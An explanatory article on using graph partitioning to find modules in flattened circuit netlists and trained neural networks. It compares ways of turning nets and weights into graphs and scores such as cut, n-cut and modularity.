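# Finding modules by graph partitioning in circuit netlists and neural network weights

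## What a netlist, a trained network and a module are

Graph partitioning divides a network of connected parts into groups so that most connections run inside the groups and few run between them. When electronics engineers have a chip's complete wiring but not the plan of its components, they use a partition as a first guess at where one component stops and the next starts. Since about 2018, machine-learning researchers have tried the same thing on trained neural networks, whose wiring comes from an automatic process that follows no plan of components. The main question in that work is whether such networks have components anyway, and whether partitioning can find them.

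### Gates, flip-flops and nets

A digital circuit processes bits (ones and zeros). A logic gate takes one or more bits and outputs a single bit by a fixed rule. For example, an AND gate outputs 1 only if all its inputs are 1, and an XOR gate outputs 1 only if its two inputs differ. Gates have no memory, so circuits store bits in flip-flops. Each flip-flop holds one bit until the next clock tick, then takes the bit at its input. A register is a group of flip-flops that together hold one number. A net is the wire that carries an output to one or more inputs.

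*Highway to HAL* (Wallat, Albartus and colleagues, 2019) defines a gate-level netlist as a set of logic gates from a particular library and the connections between them. A netlist can take the form of text or of a graph, with the gates as nodes and the connections as edges.

A four-bit counter goes up by one at every tick. Its lowest bit, b0, flips every time. Bit b1 flips when b0 is 1, b2 flips when b0 and b1 are both 1, and b3 flips when all three bits below it are 1. XORing a bit with a condition flips the bit when the condition is 1, so the next value of b2 is b2 XOR (b1 AND b0). The whole counter needs four flip-flops, three XOR gates, two AND gates and an inverter. A designer would have written "counter + 1". *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* (Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu, 2026) uses a counter to illustrate that a reverse engineer wants to recover the short expression from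 the chain of XOR and AND gates.

### From a design to a flat netlist

Designers usually write register-transfer level (RTL) code instead of drawing gates. The code describes the registers and the value each one takes in at every clock tick. It is divided into modules, which are named blocks with a list of inputs and outputs. Modules can contain other modules, as when a processor contains an arithmetic unit, which contains an adder. This nesting is the design's hierarchy.

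A synthesis program then translates the code into gates and optimises the result for size and speed. *HWRE-Bench* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the route from code to chip as a chain of lossy maps, in which synthesis drops the names, the hierarchy and the grouping of bits into words. Synthesis also has to split every register into one-bit flip-flops, and the netlist does not record which flip-flops came from the same register (*Register Aggregation for Hardware Decompilation*, 2024).

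Flattening removes the hierarchy by replacing each module with its contents until a single level of gates remains. The optimiser can then merge logic across the former module boundaries, so that one gate serves two modules. Because a partition puts every gate in exactly one group, no partition can exactly reproduce the designer's plan when two modules share a gate.

One of the circuits that Zhou and colleagues built for their tests is a crossbar, a switch that connects two controlling units to three others, with logic for decoding addresses, settling conflicts and counting errors. After synthesis and the removal of names, it consists of 2,072 cells, 188 of them flip-flops, joined by wires with labels such as n1 and n2073. Nothing in it marks which cells count errors. The circuit is small compared with modern chips, which have billions of transistors.

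*Hardware Reverse Engineering* (Fyrbiak, Strauß and colleagues, 2019) lists three ways to get a netlist without the code it came from: from a finished chip, from the configuration file of a reprogrammable chip, or from the layout, which a foundry or a supplier of circuit designs already has. In this account, the analyst has no names, module boundaries or hierarchy. Some analysts want to check a bought chip for a hidden malicious circuit or show that a competitor copied a design, while others want to copy a design themselves.

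The first way is laborious. In a survey of 187 papers, Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe the usual steps. The analyst strips off the package, often with acid, then removes the chip's layers one at a time and photographs each in overlapping tiles under an electron microscope. Software joins the tiles, aligns the layers, identifies the wires and transistors, and uses them to work out the gates and their connections. It is easier to extract the design from a reprogrammable chip, or FPGA (field-programmable gate array), which implements logic in small look-up tables. Most FPGAs lose their settings when the power goes off, so at every start they load a file called the bitstream from separate memory, where an analyst can copy it. The file's format is a trade secret, which researchers decode by generating pairs of designs that differ in one element and comparing their bitstreams.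 Some makers also encrypt the bitstream, but attackers have often bypassed the encryption.

By either route the analyst ends up with what people in the field call a "sea of gates".

### Neurons, weights and training

An artificial neural network also consists of many simple units wired together, but its units handle ordinary numbers. A neuron multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The neurons form layers, and in the simplest design, the multi-layer perceptron, every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next.

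Training sets the weights automatically. It starts with random values, runs labelled examples through the network, measures the error, and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it. It repeats these steps many thousands of times. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) uses perceptrons that recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel images. With four hidden layers of 256 neurons each and ten outputs, one for each digit, such a network has just under 400,000 weights, and like the wires of the crossbar, they have no labels to show what they do.

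Researchers often use convolutional networks for images. These networks slide small grids of weights across the picture, and the outputs from one set of grids at every position make up a channel. Filan and colleagues count each channel as a single neuron when they cluster a convolutional network.

Four training techniques change the pattern of weights that a partitioning algorithm works on. Dropout switches off a random share of the neurons at every training step (half of them, in the perceptrons of Filan and colleagues), which keeps the network from depending on any one of them. L1 regularisation adds to the error a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes many weights to or near zero. L2 regularisation uses the sum of their squares instead, which penalises large weights disproportionately. Pruning sets the smallest weights to exactly zero, usually during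 training. Filan and colleagues pruned 90% of the weights, leaving about 40,000 of 400,000, and their networks still classified about 98% of new digits correctly. They pruned partly because biologists have argued that pressure to use fewer connections is part of what makes living systems modular.

Pruning also makes a network sparser, and so more like a circuit. A gate has only a few inputs, so the presence of a wire in a netlist is informative. An unpruned perceptron has every possible connection between neighbouring layers, so one group of neurons can be more "densely wired" than another only in the sense that its neurons share heavier weights.

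### Clusters, functional modules and designed modules

Three different things go by the name of module, and arguments about neural networks often slide from one to another.

A cluster is a group of nodes that a partitioning algorithm returns, so it depends on both the wiring and the algorithm. Filan and colleagues state that their definition uses only the learned weights, not the data or the neurons' responses to it.

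A functional module is a part that does an identifiable job and interacts with the rest of the system through a limited interface. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) describes an ideal case for neural networks, in which groups of neurons perform sub-tasks, each sub-task is necessary for good performance, only one group performs it, and that group does nothing else. Real networks will at best approach this ideal, but the paper states the conditions because they can be turned into measurements. Removing a group with a necessary job should hurt the network's performance, and neurons with a common job should respond to similar features of the input.

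A designed module is a unit that somebody intended, such as a named block of RTL code or a section of a network that its builder separated from the others. However, according to *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026), separating groups of neurons in a network's architecture does not ensure that the groups take on meaningful roles.

A small experiment by Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, shows how much these can differ. They built a network from two halves of 100 neurons each. Every neuron connects to every other neuron in its half, but only a chosen fraction *p* of the possible connections between the halves are present. Each half receives its own handwritten digit, and the network must report one digit if both are odd or both are even, and the other digit if they differ. The halves could divide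 the work, with each recognising its own digit and sending the other a single bit for odd or even.

To measure how separate the halves are, Béna and Goodman use modularity, *Q*: the share of connections that run inside groups, minus the share one would expect if the same nodes were connected at random. For their network it works out as

$$Q = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1-p}{1+p}$$

so it runs from 0, when the halves are fully connected to each other, to 0.5, when nothing connects them. At *Q* = 0.35, *p* is about 0.18. That means some 1,800 connections in each direction between the halves, against 10,000 inside each, so about 85% of all connections stay at home. Any reasonable partitioning algorithm should pick out the two halves of such a graph. Yet at this level Béna and Goodman found little or no specialisation: neither half had clearly taken charge of its own digit.

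The study used three measures of specialisation. The first retrains only the last connections of each half and checks which digit that half can then identify. The second finds the few weights that matter for a digit and counts how many lie in each half. The third compares a half's activity across inputs that share a digit. By the retraining and activity measures, specialisation began to rise only above *Q* = 0.49, when fewer than 1% of the possible cross-connections remained. The weight measure began to rise earlier, but only slightly until *Q* reached about 0.4. These results come from one small task with two groups, so the exact thresholds may not hold for anything larger. Still, the halves were designed as clusters and were not functional modules, and one counterexample is enough to show that a cluster need not be a functional module.

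A cluster can also be well separated without being meaningful. Filan and colleagues sometimes found that networks trained with L2 regularisation got nearly perfect separation scores, apparently because a few neurons were almost entirely disconnected from the rest. They retrained those networks because they thought the score did not describe the bulk of the network.

The weights can also mislead because networks with different weights can compute the same function. Doubling all the weights coming into a ReLU neuron, along with its bias, and halving all the weights going out doesn't change what the network computes, but it does change the weight graph and possibly its clusters. For this reason, when Filan and colleagues trained networks to be easy to divide, they fixed the scale of each neuron's incoming weights.

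### The analogy, and where it gives out

The argument for applying graph partitioning to neural networks as well as chips is that a flattened netlist and a trained network are both graphs with unlabeled nodes, too large to understand by reading node by node. In both cases, the hope is that densely connected parts have their own jobs, so that an algorithm that uses only the wiring can find pieces a person can study one at a time. This is plausible for circuits, since designers tend to keep closely cooperating logic in one module and connect modules through narrower interfaces. For networks, Filan and colleagues proposed it as a hope, and they found enough clustering in trained networks for it to remain reasonable.

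The analogy fails in testing, because a chip usually has a design to check against. A researcher can take an open design, synthesise and flatten it, remove the names, partition the result, and count how many gates are grouped with gates from the same original module. An analyst with an unknown chip has no original design to compare against, but can choose a method that did well on known designs. Function can be checked without source code. Efe and colleagues use the netlist as the specification, and a formal tool either proves that the recovered code is equivalent to it or produces a counterexample. The proof covers only what the circuit does, so a gate-by-gate copy would also pass, as would code with module boundaries in odd places.

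A trained network has no known correct division into modules to check a result against, because no version of it with module names ever existed. This makes a negative result hard to interpret. If partitioning finds no modules in a chip, the researcher can check the design to see whether the method missed something. If it finds none in a network, the network may have no modules, or its modules may overlap or take a form that the weights don't show. A positive result is only a little easier to interpret, since any network can be divided into groups somehow.

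Researchers have two substitutes for a known correct division. One is to train on a task with obvious parts. Filan and colleagues put two digits side by side in one image and asked for their sum modulo 10, expecting some neurons to process the left half and others the right, though nothing in the training enforces this. The other is to compare with chance. Researchers shuffle the weights and check whether the real network divides more cleanly, or switch off a cluster and check whether that does more damage than switching off randomly chosen neurons from the same layer. Such comparisons can show that a cluster is unusual, but not that it is the right one.

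Partitioning a netlist and partitioning a trained network involve the same steps. The first is to build a graph by deciding what counts as a node and how strongly two nodes are joined. This includes deciding how to turn a net that feeds forty gates, or a grid of convolutional weights, into edges. The second is to choose a score that ranks one division above another. The third is to search for a division that scores well, because the number of divisions grows too quickly to score them all. Twenty gates can be split into two groups in 524,287 ways, and for the 2,072 cells of the crossbar the number of ways has more than 600 digits. The last step is to test the result, because a search will return its best division for any graph, even one wired at random.

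## Turning a circuit or a neural network into a graph

A partitioning algorithm uses only the graph's nodes, edges and edge weights, so the way the graph is built determines much of the result. Two correct graphs of the same netlist or trained network can favour different divisions.

### Gates, nets and hyperedges

In a graph of a circuit, the nodes are usually gates, with flip-flops counted as gates. Alpert and Kahng, in *Recent Directions in Netlist Partitioning*, also describe an "intersection graph", in which the nodes are nets and an edge joins two nets that share a gate. The method in *Reverse Engineering Digital ICs through Geometric Embedding of Circuit Graphs* also works with wires, computing coordinates for each one and using them to match the blocks of an unknown circuit to those of a reference design. If the nodes are nets, a further rule is needed to turn groups of nets into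 groups of gates.

Edges are harder, because an ordinary edge joins exactly two nodes and a net can join many. In the four-bit counter, the flip-flop that stores b0 drives the inverter, the XOR gate for b1, and the AND gate that combines b0 with b1, so one net connects four gates. Representing this net exactly requires a hypergraph, which is like a graph except that its edges (hyperedges) can join any number of nodes. Alpert and Kahng note that a hypergraph matches a netlist exactly as long as no net connects to the same gate twice.

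A division cuts a net if the net's gates lie in more than one group, and the usual penalty for a division is the number of nets it cuts. The b0 net adds 1 to the penalty whether only its AND gate is on the other side or two of its gates are. This fits the hardware, since a single signal crosses the boundary in both cases.

### Cliques and stars

Spectral clustering and many other methods need an ordinary graph, so researchers convert each net into ordinary edges. *Hypergraph Cuts with General Splitting Functions* (2020) describes clique expansion as arguably the most popular way to do this. It joins every pair of gates on the net. The standard weight for each edge is 1/(*k* − 1), where *k* is the number of gates on the net, and if two gates share several nets, their weights add up. Splitting the net with *s* gates on one side then costs

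$$\frac{s(k-s)}{k-1}$$

The total weight of the cut edges is 1 for every possible split of a net with two or three gates. The b0 net has four gates, so splitting off one gate cuts three edges of weight 1/3, for a total of 1, but splitting the net into two pairs cuts four edges, for a total of 4/3.

No choice of weights for the six edges makes every split of a four-gate net cost 1. There are four ways to split off one gate, and each edge is cut in two of them, so for these splits to cost 1, the weights must add up to 2. There are three ways to split the net into pairs, and each edge is again cut in two of them, so for these splits to cost 1, the weights must add up to 1.5. Wagner, Ihler and Wagner (1992), in *Modeling Hypergraphs by Graphs with the same Mincut Properties*, proved that no weighted graph reproduces the cuts of every hypergraph. Adding nodes solves the problem only if some edges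 can have negative weights, which spectral clustering does not allow.

For large nets the error can be very large, and changing the edge weight only changes which splits are wrong. Alpert and Kahng list several alternatives to the standard weight. With one of them, 4/(*k*(*k* − 1)), the total weight of a net's cut edges averages 1 when its gates are divided between two groups at random, but is close to 0 when a single gate is split off a large net.

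Star expansion adds a new node for each net and joins every gate on the net to it. *VLSI Hypergraph Partitioning with Deep Learning* (2024) points out that the number of edges grows in proportion to the size of the net, while in a clique it grows with the square. The new node has zero weight, so it doesn't count when an algorithm balances the sizes of the groups, but the algorithm still has to put it in some group. Putting it with the majority of the net's gates cuts the fewest edges, so the penalty for splitting the net is the number of gates in the minority. *Parameterized Correlation Clustering in Hypergraphs and Bipartite Graphs* (2020) proves that the star reproduces this linear penalty exactly.

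A star also keeps all the information in the netlist, but a clique does not, as *Hypergraph Analysis Toolbox for Chromosome Conformation* (2022) explains. For example, two nets that each join gates A, B and C produce the same weighted triangle as three nets that join A to B, B to C and A to C, so the triangle could have come from either circuit.

A third conversion, fan-out expansion, adds edges only between the gate that drives the net and the gates it feeds. The table compares the conversions for a net with 1,000 gates. Edges in the star and the fan-out expansion have weight 1.

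| Representation | Edges | Cost of splitting off one gate | Cost of splitting the net in half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperedge | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clique, weight 1/(*k* − 1) | 499,500 | 1 | about 250 |
| Clique, weight 4/(*k*(*k* − 1)) | 499,500 | 0.004 | about 1 |
| Star | 1,000 | 1 | 500 |
| Fan-out | 999 | 1, or 999 if it is the driver | 500 |

*Hypergraph Cuts with General Splitting Functions* describes the Lawler expansion, an exact conversion for algorithms that find a minimum-weight cut between two groups in a directed graph. Each net gets an entry node and an exit node. Edges of infinite weight run from each gate on the net to the entry node and from the exit node to each gate, and one edge of weight 1 runs from entry to exit. The weight of a cut includes only edges that run from the first group to the second. Any gate in the first group therefore forces the entry node into that group,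 and any gate in the second forces the exit node into the second, so the edge of weight 1 is cut exactly when the net is split. Spectral clustering cannot use this conversion because it needs undirected edges.

It is less clear how much the conversion matters in practice. In *Multilevel Hypergraph Partitioning*, Karypis, Aggarwal and colleagues (1999) argue that it matters considerably, because an algorithm on the converted graph evaluates each move by the edges it cuts, while the aim is to cut fewer nets. Their program, hMETIS, works directly on the hypergraph, and its partitions were on average 6–23% better than those of other leading programs. Some of those programs also worked on hypergraphs, though, so the representation can't explain the whole difference. Alpert and Kahng, however, report a researcher's observation that a standard algorithm can find better partitions on the clique graph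 than on the original hypergraph. This may be because the objective function distinguishes more finely between partitions on the graph.

Fogaça, Kahng and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Placement-Relevant Clusters With Fast Modularity-Based Clustering*, ran a clustering algorithm on netlists and found that the way they turned nets into edges could significantly change the quality of the clusters. Their best conversion combined a clique weight with a weight that depends on how far a net lies from the chip's inputs and outputs. They judged clusters by whether the gates in each one ended up near each other in the finished layout, so the study doesn't settle which conversion is best for recovering a designer's modules.

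### Clock, reset and other large nets

Nets join three to five gates on average, but a few join hundreds or thousands. The clock goes to every flip-flop it controls, and reset and test signals can reach nearly as many. If a single clock drives all 188 flip-flops in Zhou and colleagues' crossbar, its clique has 17,578 edges. The roughly 2,000 other nets would together produce about 12,000 edges if each joined four cells. Alpert and Kahng report that some methods discard large nets because the algorithms rely on most pairs of gates having no edge.

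A star would keep the number of edges down, but large nets also distort the result. With the standard clique weight, a net with *k* gates gives each gate *k* − 1 edges of weight 1/(*k* − 1), so every net adds 1 to the total edge weight of each gate on it. Consider a flip-flop with clock, reset, data in and data out nets. Half of its edge weight is on the clock and reset nets, spread evenly over all the flip-flops they reach. Those edges carry almost no information about which module the flip-flop belongs to, and they hold flip-flops from different modules together. Partitioning the hypergraph directly avoids this distortion, but Karypis and colleagues found that algorithms that improve a partition by moving gates are quite ineffective on large nets that span several groups.

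Removing large nets can also discard useful information. Kahng's *Futures for Partitioning in Physical Design* lists the structure of the clock and test circuitry, which engineers temporarily remove before layout, among the design knowledge that partitioning tools cannot easily capture. On a chip with two clocks, the clock nets show which flip-flops run together. On a smaller scale, the enable signal that controls when a 32-bit register loads a new value drives 32 flip-flops and is one of the best clues that they belong together. A rule that drops every net with more than 20 gates would remove this signal, while a limit of 100 would keep it.

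### Direction and gate type

According to Alpert and Kahng, many algorithms ignore which gate drives a net or assume that the information isn't available. Representing a net as a clique or an undirected star discards that information.

Some structures exist only in the directed graph. Wallat and colleagues use their tool, HAL, to look for finite state machines, which are control circuits that store a state and move to the next one at each clock tick. HAL finds candidates by searching for strongly connected components, which are sets of gates in which a signal can travel from any gate to any other. Feedback creates these components. In the counter, for example, the output of the flip-flop for b1 goes through an XOR gate back to the flip-flop's input. If edges had no direction, every path would run both ways, so any connected circuit would be a single component and the search would find nothing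 useful.

The graph also omits each gate's function, so an AND gate and an XOR gate with the same neighbours become identical nodes. Kahng gives an example where this kind of information matters. A weak gate drives a repeater, which strengthens the signal and passes it on to a receiver. Each of the two nets connects two gates, so a partitioning algorithm penalizes cutting either one equally, but keeping the weak gate next to the repeater is better electrically.

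### The weight graph

Each connection in a neural network joins exactly two neurons, so the graph doesn't need hyperedges. Converting the network to a graph is still difficult because every connection has a strength and a sign, and the strength depends partly on an arbitrary choice of scale.

To turn a perceptron into a graph, Filan and colleagues first make each neuron a node, including the input pixels and the ten outputs. This gives 1,818 nodes for their MNIST perceptron. An undirected edge joins two neurons in adjacent layers, and its weight is the absolute value of the network's weight between them, so a weight of −0.3 becomes an edge of 0.3. A weight that pruning has set to zero gets no edge, and if a neuron loses all its edges, they leave it out of the graph.

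In a convolutional network, the nodes are channels. A small grid of weights, often 3 by 3, connects each channel to each channel of the next layer. Filan and colleagues reduce this grid to one number with the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values. A signed sum would fail because a grid that detects edges in a picture often has positive and negative weights that cancel out. They also tried the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squares, which is relatively larger for grids with a few large weights. For example, nine weights of 0.1 have an L1 norm of 0.9 and an L2 norm of 0.3, while a single weight of 0.9 has a value of 0.9 for both. The results were essentially the same, so this choice seems to matter little.

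Many convolutional networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each channel's values between layers. It subtracts the channel's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and then multiplies by a scaling factor that the network learns, called γ. (It also adds a learned constant.) The raw weights therefore don't show how strongly one channel affects the next. Filan and colleagues correct for this by dividing the weights by the running estimate of the standard deviation and multiplying them by γ. Hod and colleagues do the same and add a small constant ε to the variance:

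$$\text{edge weight} = \lVert \text{filter slice} \rVert_1 \cdot \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}}$$

For convolutional networks, both groups leave out the input layer and the fully connected ("dense") layers at the end. In the small network that Filan and colleagues tested, this leaves three layers of 64 channels, or 192 nodes and at most 8,192 edges. The graph omits the dense layer of 128 neurons, which combines the channels' outputs into an answer. Results about this network's "clusterability" therefore apply only to its convolutional part, whereas results for a perceptron cover the whole network, from pixels to answer.

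Hod and colleagues also clustered each network in two ways, first as a whole and then layer by layer, using only each layer's connections to adjacent layers. Skip connections carry a layer's output past the next layers, so one channel can feed several layers. Hod and colleagues count such a channel as several neurons. In transformers, where skip connections run through the whole network, researchers often choose nodes other than neurons.

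### The correlation graph

Hod and colleagues also tested an alternative that does not use the weights and instead joins neurons that behave alike. They ran a set of validation images through the network and recorded how strongly each neuron responded to each image. A channel responds at many positions in an image, so they took the L1 norm of its responses. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between two neurons, which compares the order of the images when sorted by each neuron's response. It equals 1 if the order is the same for both neurons, even if their responses are not linearly related. Hod and colleagues chose it because networks are nonlinear. The edge weight is the square of the correlation.

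They use the responses before ReLU turns negative values into zero, because they expected differences between negative values to carry information about whether a feature is present. For example, a neuron's responses of −0.1 and −5 to two images would both become zero after ReLU.

The correlation graph can have an edge between any two neurons, including neurons in the same layer or several layers apart, so it could have 18,336 edges for the 192 channels above. Two neurons in the same layer that detect the same curve are strongly connected in this graph. They have no weight between them, so the weight graph can link them only through neurons they share. A cluster in the weight graph is a group of neurons with large weights between them, while a cluster in the correlation graph is a group that responds to the same images, perhaps without any weights between its members.

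Hod and colleagues give an example of how much the choice of graph can change a result. They divided the same VGG network, a standard convolutional design, in four ways, using either weights or correlations and either the whole network or single layers. They then tested whether the neurons in each group responded to similar features. Unlike the weight-based divisions, both correlation-based divisions scored above 2 on a scale where random groups score 0.98.

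### Rescaling a neuron

Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive factor, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same factor, can change the weight graph a lot without changing the function the network computes. For example, if the neuron's incoming edge weights sum to 1 and its outgoing edge weights also sum to 1, a factor of 10 changes these sums to 10 and 0.1. The incoming share of the neuron's total edge weight then rises from 50% to 99%.

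Rescaling a neuron's weights can move it to a different cluster. A neuron whose inputs come mostly from cluster A and whose outputs go mostly to cluster B could fit in either. Scaling its incoming weights up and its outgoing weights down puts it in A, and the opposite puts it in B. Multiplying the incoming weights of every neuron in a layer by 1,000 and dividing their outgoing weights by 1,000 almost disconnects the layer from the next one, so a cut between the two layers looks excellent.

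Comparison with shuffled copies helps when layers differ in scale, because Filan and colleagues shuffle weights only within a layer, so each copy keeps the layer's scale. It doesn't help when neurons within a layer differ in scale, since shuffling spreads one neuron's enlarged weights over the others. Some training methods, such as L2 regularisation, also limit the problem. Ignoring biases, the L2 penalty is smallest when a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights have equal sums of squares, so it tends to pull each neuron towards that balance. Without such a penalty, the scale depends on the random starting weights and the course of training.

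Filan and colleagues use a direct fix in one experiment. For each hidden neuron with incoming weights *w* and bias *b*, they calculate the length

$$x = \sqrt{b^2 + \sum_j w_j^2}$$

and multiply the incoming weights and the bias by √2/*x* and the outgoing weights by *x*/√2. They do this one layer at a time, from the first hidden layer onwards. For example, a neuron with incoming weights 3 and 4, no bias and an outgoing weight of 1 has *x* = 5, and ends up with incoming weights of about 0.85 and 1.13 and an outgoing weight of about 3.54. The rescaled version of the same neuron, with weights 30, 40 and 0.1, has *x* = 50 and ends up with the same three numbers.

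They normalise incoming weights only when they train perceptrons with an added penalty that rewards a clusterable weight graph, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by rescaling neurons instead of changing the pattern of connections. Their main measurements use the trained weights unnormalised, so those scores reflect the scale of the neurons as well as the pattern of connections. Normalising in every case would remove this ambiguity, but only by convention, since fixing the length of the outgoing weights instead would be just as valid and would give a different graph.

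The batch-normalisation correction solves part of the problem for convolutional networks. If all the weights into a channel grow tenfold, so does the standard deviation, and the corrected weights stay the same. But multiplying γ and the added constant by 10 and dividing the channel's outgoing weights by 10 still changes the graph without changing the function. None of these rescalings affects the correlation graph, because multiplying a neuron's responses by a positive number doesn't change the order of the images when they are ranked by response.

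### Signs, biases and data

Spectral clustering needs edge weights of zero or more, so both graphs drop signs, one by taking absolute values and the other by squaring. If two neurons feed a third with weights of 2 and −2, the first excites it and the second inhibits it, but their edges to it have the same weight. Likewise, the correlation graph joins two neurons whose responses always move in opposite directions as strongly as two whose responses always move together.

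The weight graph also leaves out biases. A neuron with a large negative bias may never get a sum above zero, so its ReLU always outputs zero. Its edges can still be among the heaviest in the graph.

Finally, the weight graph does not reflect which inputs the network receives. Some pixels near the border of MNIST images are zero (black) in every image. The weights attached to them never affect the output, so if training includes no penalty on weights, they keep their random starting values, and in an unpruned perceptron they all become edges. The correlation graph does depend on the data, so a different set of validation images gives a different graph for the same network.

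## Scoring a division into groups: cuts and modularity

The common scores all rank a division higher when connections are heavy within groups and light between them. They differ mainly in how they treat group size, which affects the modules that partitioning can find.

A graph with six nodes is enough to compare these scores. Nodes 1, 2 and 3 form a triangle, nodes 4, 5 and 6 form another, and one edge joins node 3 to node 4. The graph has seven edges, each of weight 1. The natural division separates the two triangles. A bad division into groups of the same size puts nodes 1, 2 and 4 in one group and nodes 3, 5 and 6 in the other.

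### Cut size and balance

The cut size of a division is the total weight of the edges that run between groups. For a division of the nodes into *k* groups X₁ to X*ₖ*, it is

$$\text{cut} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{k} W(X_i,\bar X_i)$$

where *W*(X*ᵢ*, X̄*ᵢ*) is the total weight of the edges from group *i* to the rest of the graph. The sum counts each cut edge from both sides, so the formula halves it. The natural division cuts one edge and the bad one cuts five.

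Putting every node in one group gives a cut of 0, so a search for the smallest cut has to fix the number of groups in advance. Even then, the smallest cut often just separates one node from the rest (von Luxburg, 2007, *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*). In the example, if we add a second edge between the triangles, from node 2 to node 5, and a node 7 connected only to node 1, separating the triangles cuts two edges, while splitting off node 7 cuts one.

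Chip layout tools avoid such splits with a balance constraint. *Scalable High-Quality Hypergraph Partitioning* (2023) gives the standard form, which limits the size *c* of every group:

$$c(X_i) \le (1+\varepsilon)\left\lceil \frac{c(V)}{k} \right\rceil$$

Here *c*(V) is the size of the whole circuit, the brackets mean rounding up, and ε is the imbalance the engineer will accept. Zhou and colleagues' crossbar has 2,072 cells, so dividing it into four groups with an ε of 3% allows at most 533 cells in each group.

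These tools minimise either the number of cut nets or the connectivity metric, which counts the groups each net reaches beyond the first. A net with gates in three groups adds 2 to the connectivity metric but 1 to the number of cut nets. For an ordinary graph, both measures equal the cut size, as *More Recent Advances in (Hyper)Graph Partitioning* (2022) notes.

Balance makes sense in layout because each group has to fit into a region with limited room. *A Multi-Level Framework for Multi-Objective Hypergraph Partitioning* (2025) writes the constraint as an upper limit on each group's resources. The modules that designers write have no such limit. Suppose a chip has a multiplier of 9,000 gates and a controller of 1,000. With two groups and an ε of 3%, no group can have more than 5,150 gates, so every permitted division splits the multiplier, even if only a few wires connect it to the controller.

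### Ratio cut and normalised cut

Ratio cut and normalised cut (n-cut) replace the fixed limit with a softer preference for large groups. Both divide the weight that leaves each group by the group's size, then add up the results:

$$\text{ratio cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_i,\bar X_i)}{|X_i|} \qquad\qquad \text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_i,\bar X_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}$$

Ratio cut measures size by the number of nodes, |X*ᵢ*|. N-cut measures it by volume, the sum of the nodes' degrees, where a node's degree is the total weight of its edges. An edge inside a group adds its weight to the volume twice, once at each end, and an edge that leaves the group adds its weight once. Each triangle has a volume of 7, with 6 from its own edges and 1 from the joining edge, so the natural division has an n-cut of 1/7 + 1/7 = 2/7.

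The table gives the scores of four divisions of the six-node graph. Lower scores are better for the three cuts, and higher scores are better for modularity (*Q*), defined below.

| Division | Cut | Ratio cut | N-cut | *Q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6} | 1 | 2/3 | 2/7 ≈ 0.286 | 0.357 |
| {1, 2, 4} and {3, 5, 6} | 5 | 10/3 | 10/7 ≈ 1.429 | −0.214 |
| {1} and all the rest | 2 | 12/5 | 7/6 ≈ 1.167 | −0.041 |
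| All nodes in one group | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dividing the cut by group size discourages splitting off single nodes. In the graph with node 7 added, separating the triangles has an n-cut of 0.45, and splitting off node 7 has an n-cut of 1.06. Both divisions have the same ratio cut, 7/6, because node 7 counts as a full node in that score even though it has only one edge.

*Certifying Global Optimality of Graph Cuts via Semidefinite Relaxation* (2018) notes that ratio cut and N-cut behave similarly when all nodes have similar degrees. They may differ in a weight graph, where degrees can vary widely. Suppose 100 nearly dead neurons each have a single edge, of weight 0.01, to the main body of a network. Splitting them off cuts a total weight of 1. Ratio cut divides this by the group's 100 nodes, so the group adds only 0.01 to the score. N-cut divides it by the group's volume of 1, so the group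 adds 1, the most any group can add, because none of its edge weight stays inside. Doubling every weight in the network also doubles ratio cut but leaves N-cut unchanged.

However, neither score enforces balance. If a division has eleven tiny groups that are almost disconnected from the network and one group with everything else, its n-cut is near zero, because hardly any weight leaves any group. Filan and colleagues got near-perfect scores this way in some networks trained with L2 regularisation, and rejected those scores.

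### What an n-cut value means

A random walk gives one interpretation of n-cut. A walker moves between nodes, choosing each edge with probability proportional to its weight. If the walker starts at a node chosen with probability proportional to its degree, the n-cut of two groups is the chance that a walker in the first group leaves it on the next step, plus the same chance for the second group. In the natural division, both chances are 1/7. Von Luxburg states this result for graphs that are not bipartite. A graph is bipartite if its nodes split into two sets with edges only between the sets. A perceptron's weight graph is bipartite because every edge joins an odd-numbered layer to an even-numbered one. The result still holds there because it depends only on the starting probabilities and one step.

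Filan and colleagues interpret the n-cut for any number of clusters, *k*, without using a random walk. They cut every edge in half and give each half the weight of the whole edge. They then pick a cluster uniformly at random and pick one of the halves attached to it, with probability proportional to weight. The probability that this half belongs to an edge leaving the cluster is the n-cut divided by *k*, so n-cut/*k* is the average share of a cluster's edge weight that crosses its boundary.

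n-cut/*k* is an average over clusters, so a small cluster counts as much as a large one. If a cluster with a volume of 10 has half its volume in edges to a cluster with a volume of 990, n-cut/*k* is about 25%, although only 1% of the graph's edge weight crosses the boundary.

An n-cut also depends heavily on *k*. If edge halves were joined at random, the expected share of a cluster's edge weight leaving it would be 1 minus the cluster's share of the total volume. The volume shares add up to 1, so the expected n-cut would be *k* − 1, whatever the cluster sizes. For the 12 clusters in Filan and colleagues' main experiments, that is 11. Their perceptrons start training with n-cuts between 10.2 and 10.4, so about 86% of the average cluster's edge weight leaves it. When they varied *k* for pruned perceptrons trained on MNIST without dropout, the mean n-cut was 2.0 with 4 clusters, 4.6 with 7 and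 7.1 with 10. The share of weight leaving the average cluster rose from 50% to 65% and then 71%, even though the training was the same. A search can find a division with an n-cut below *k* − 1 even in a randomly wired graph, so *k* − 1 is only a rough reference point.

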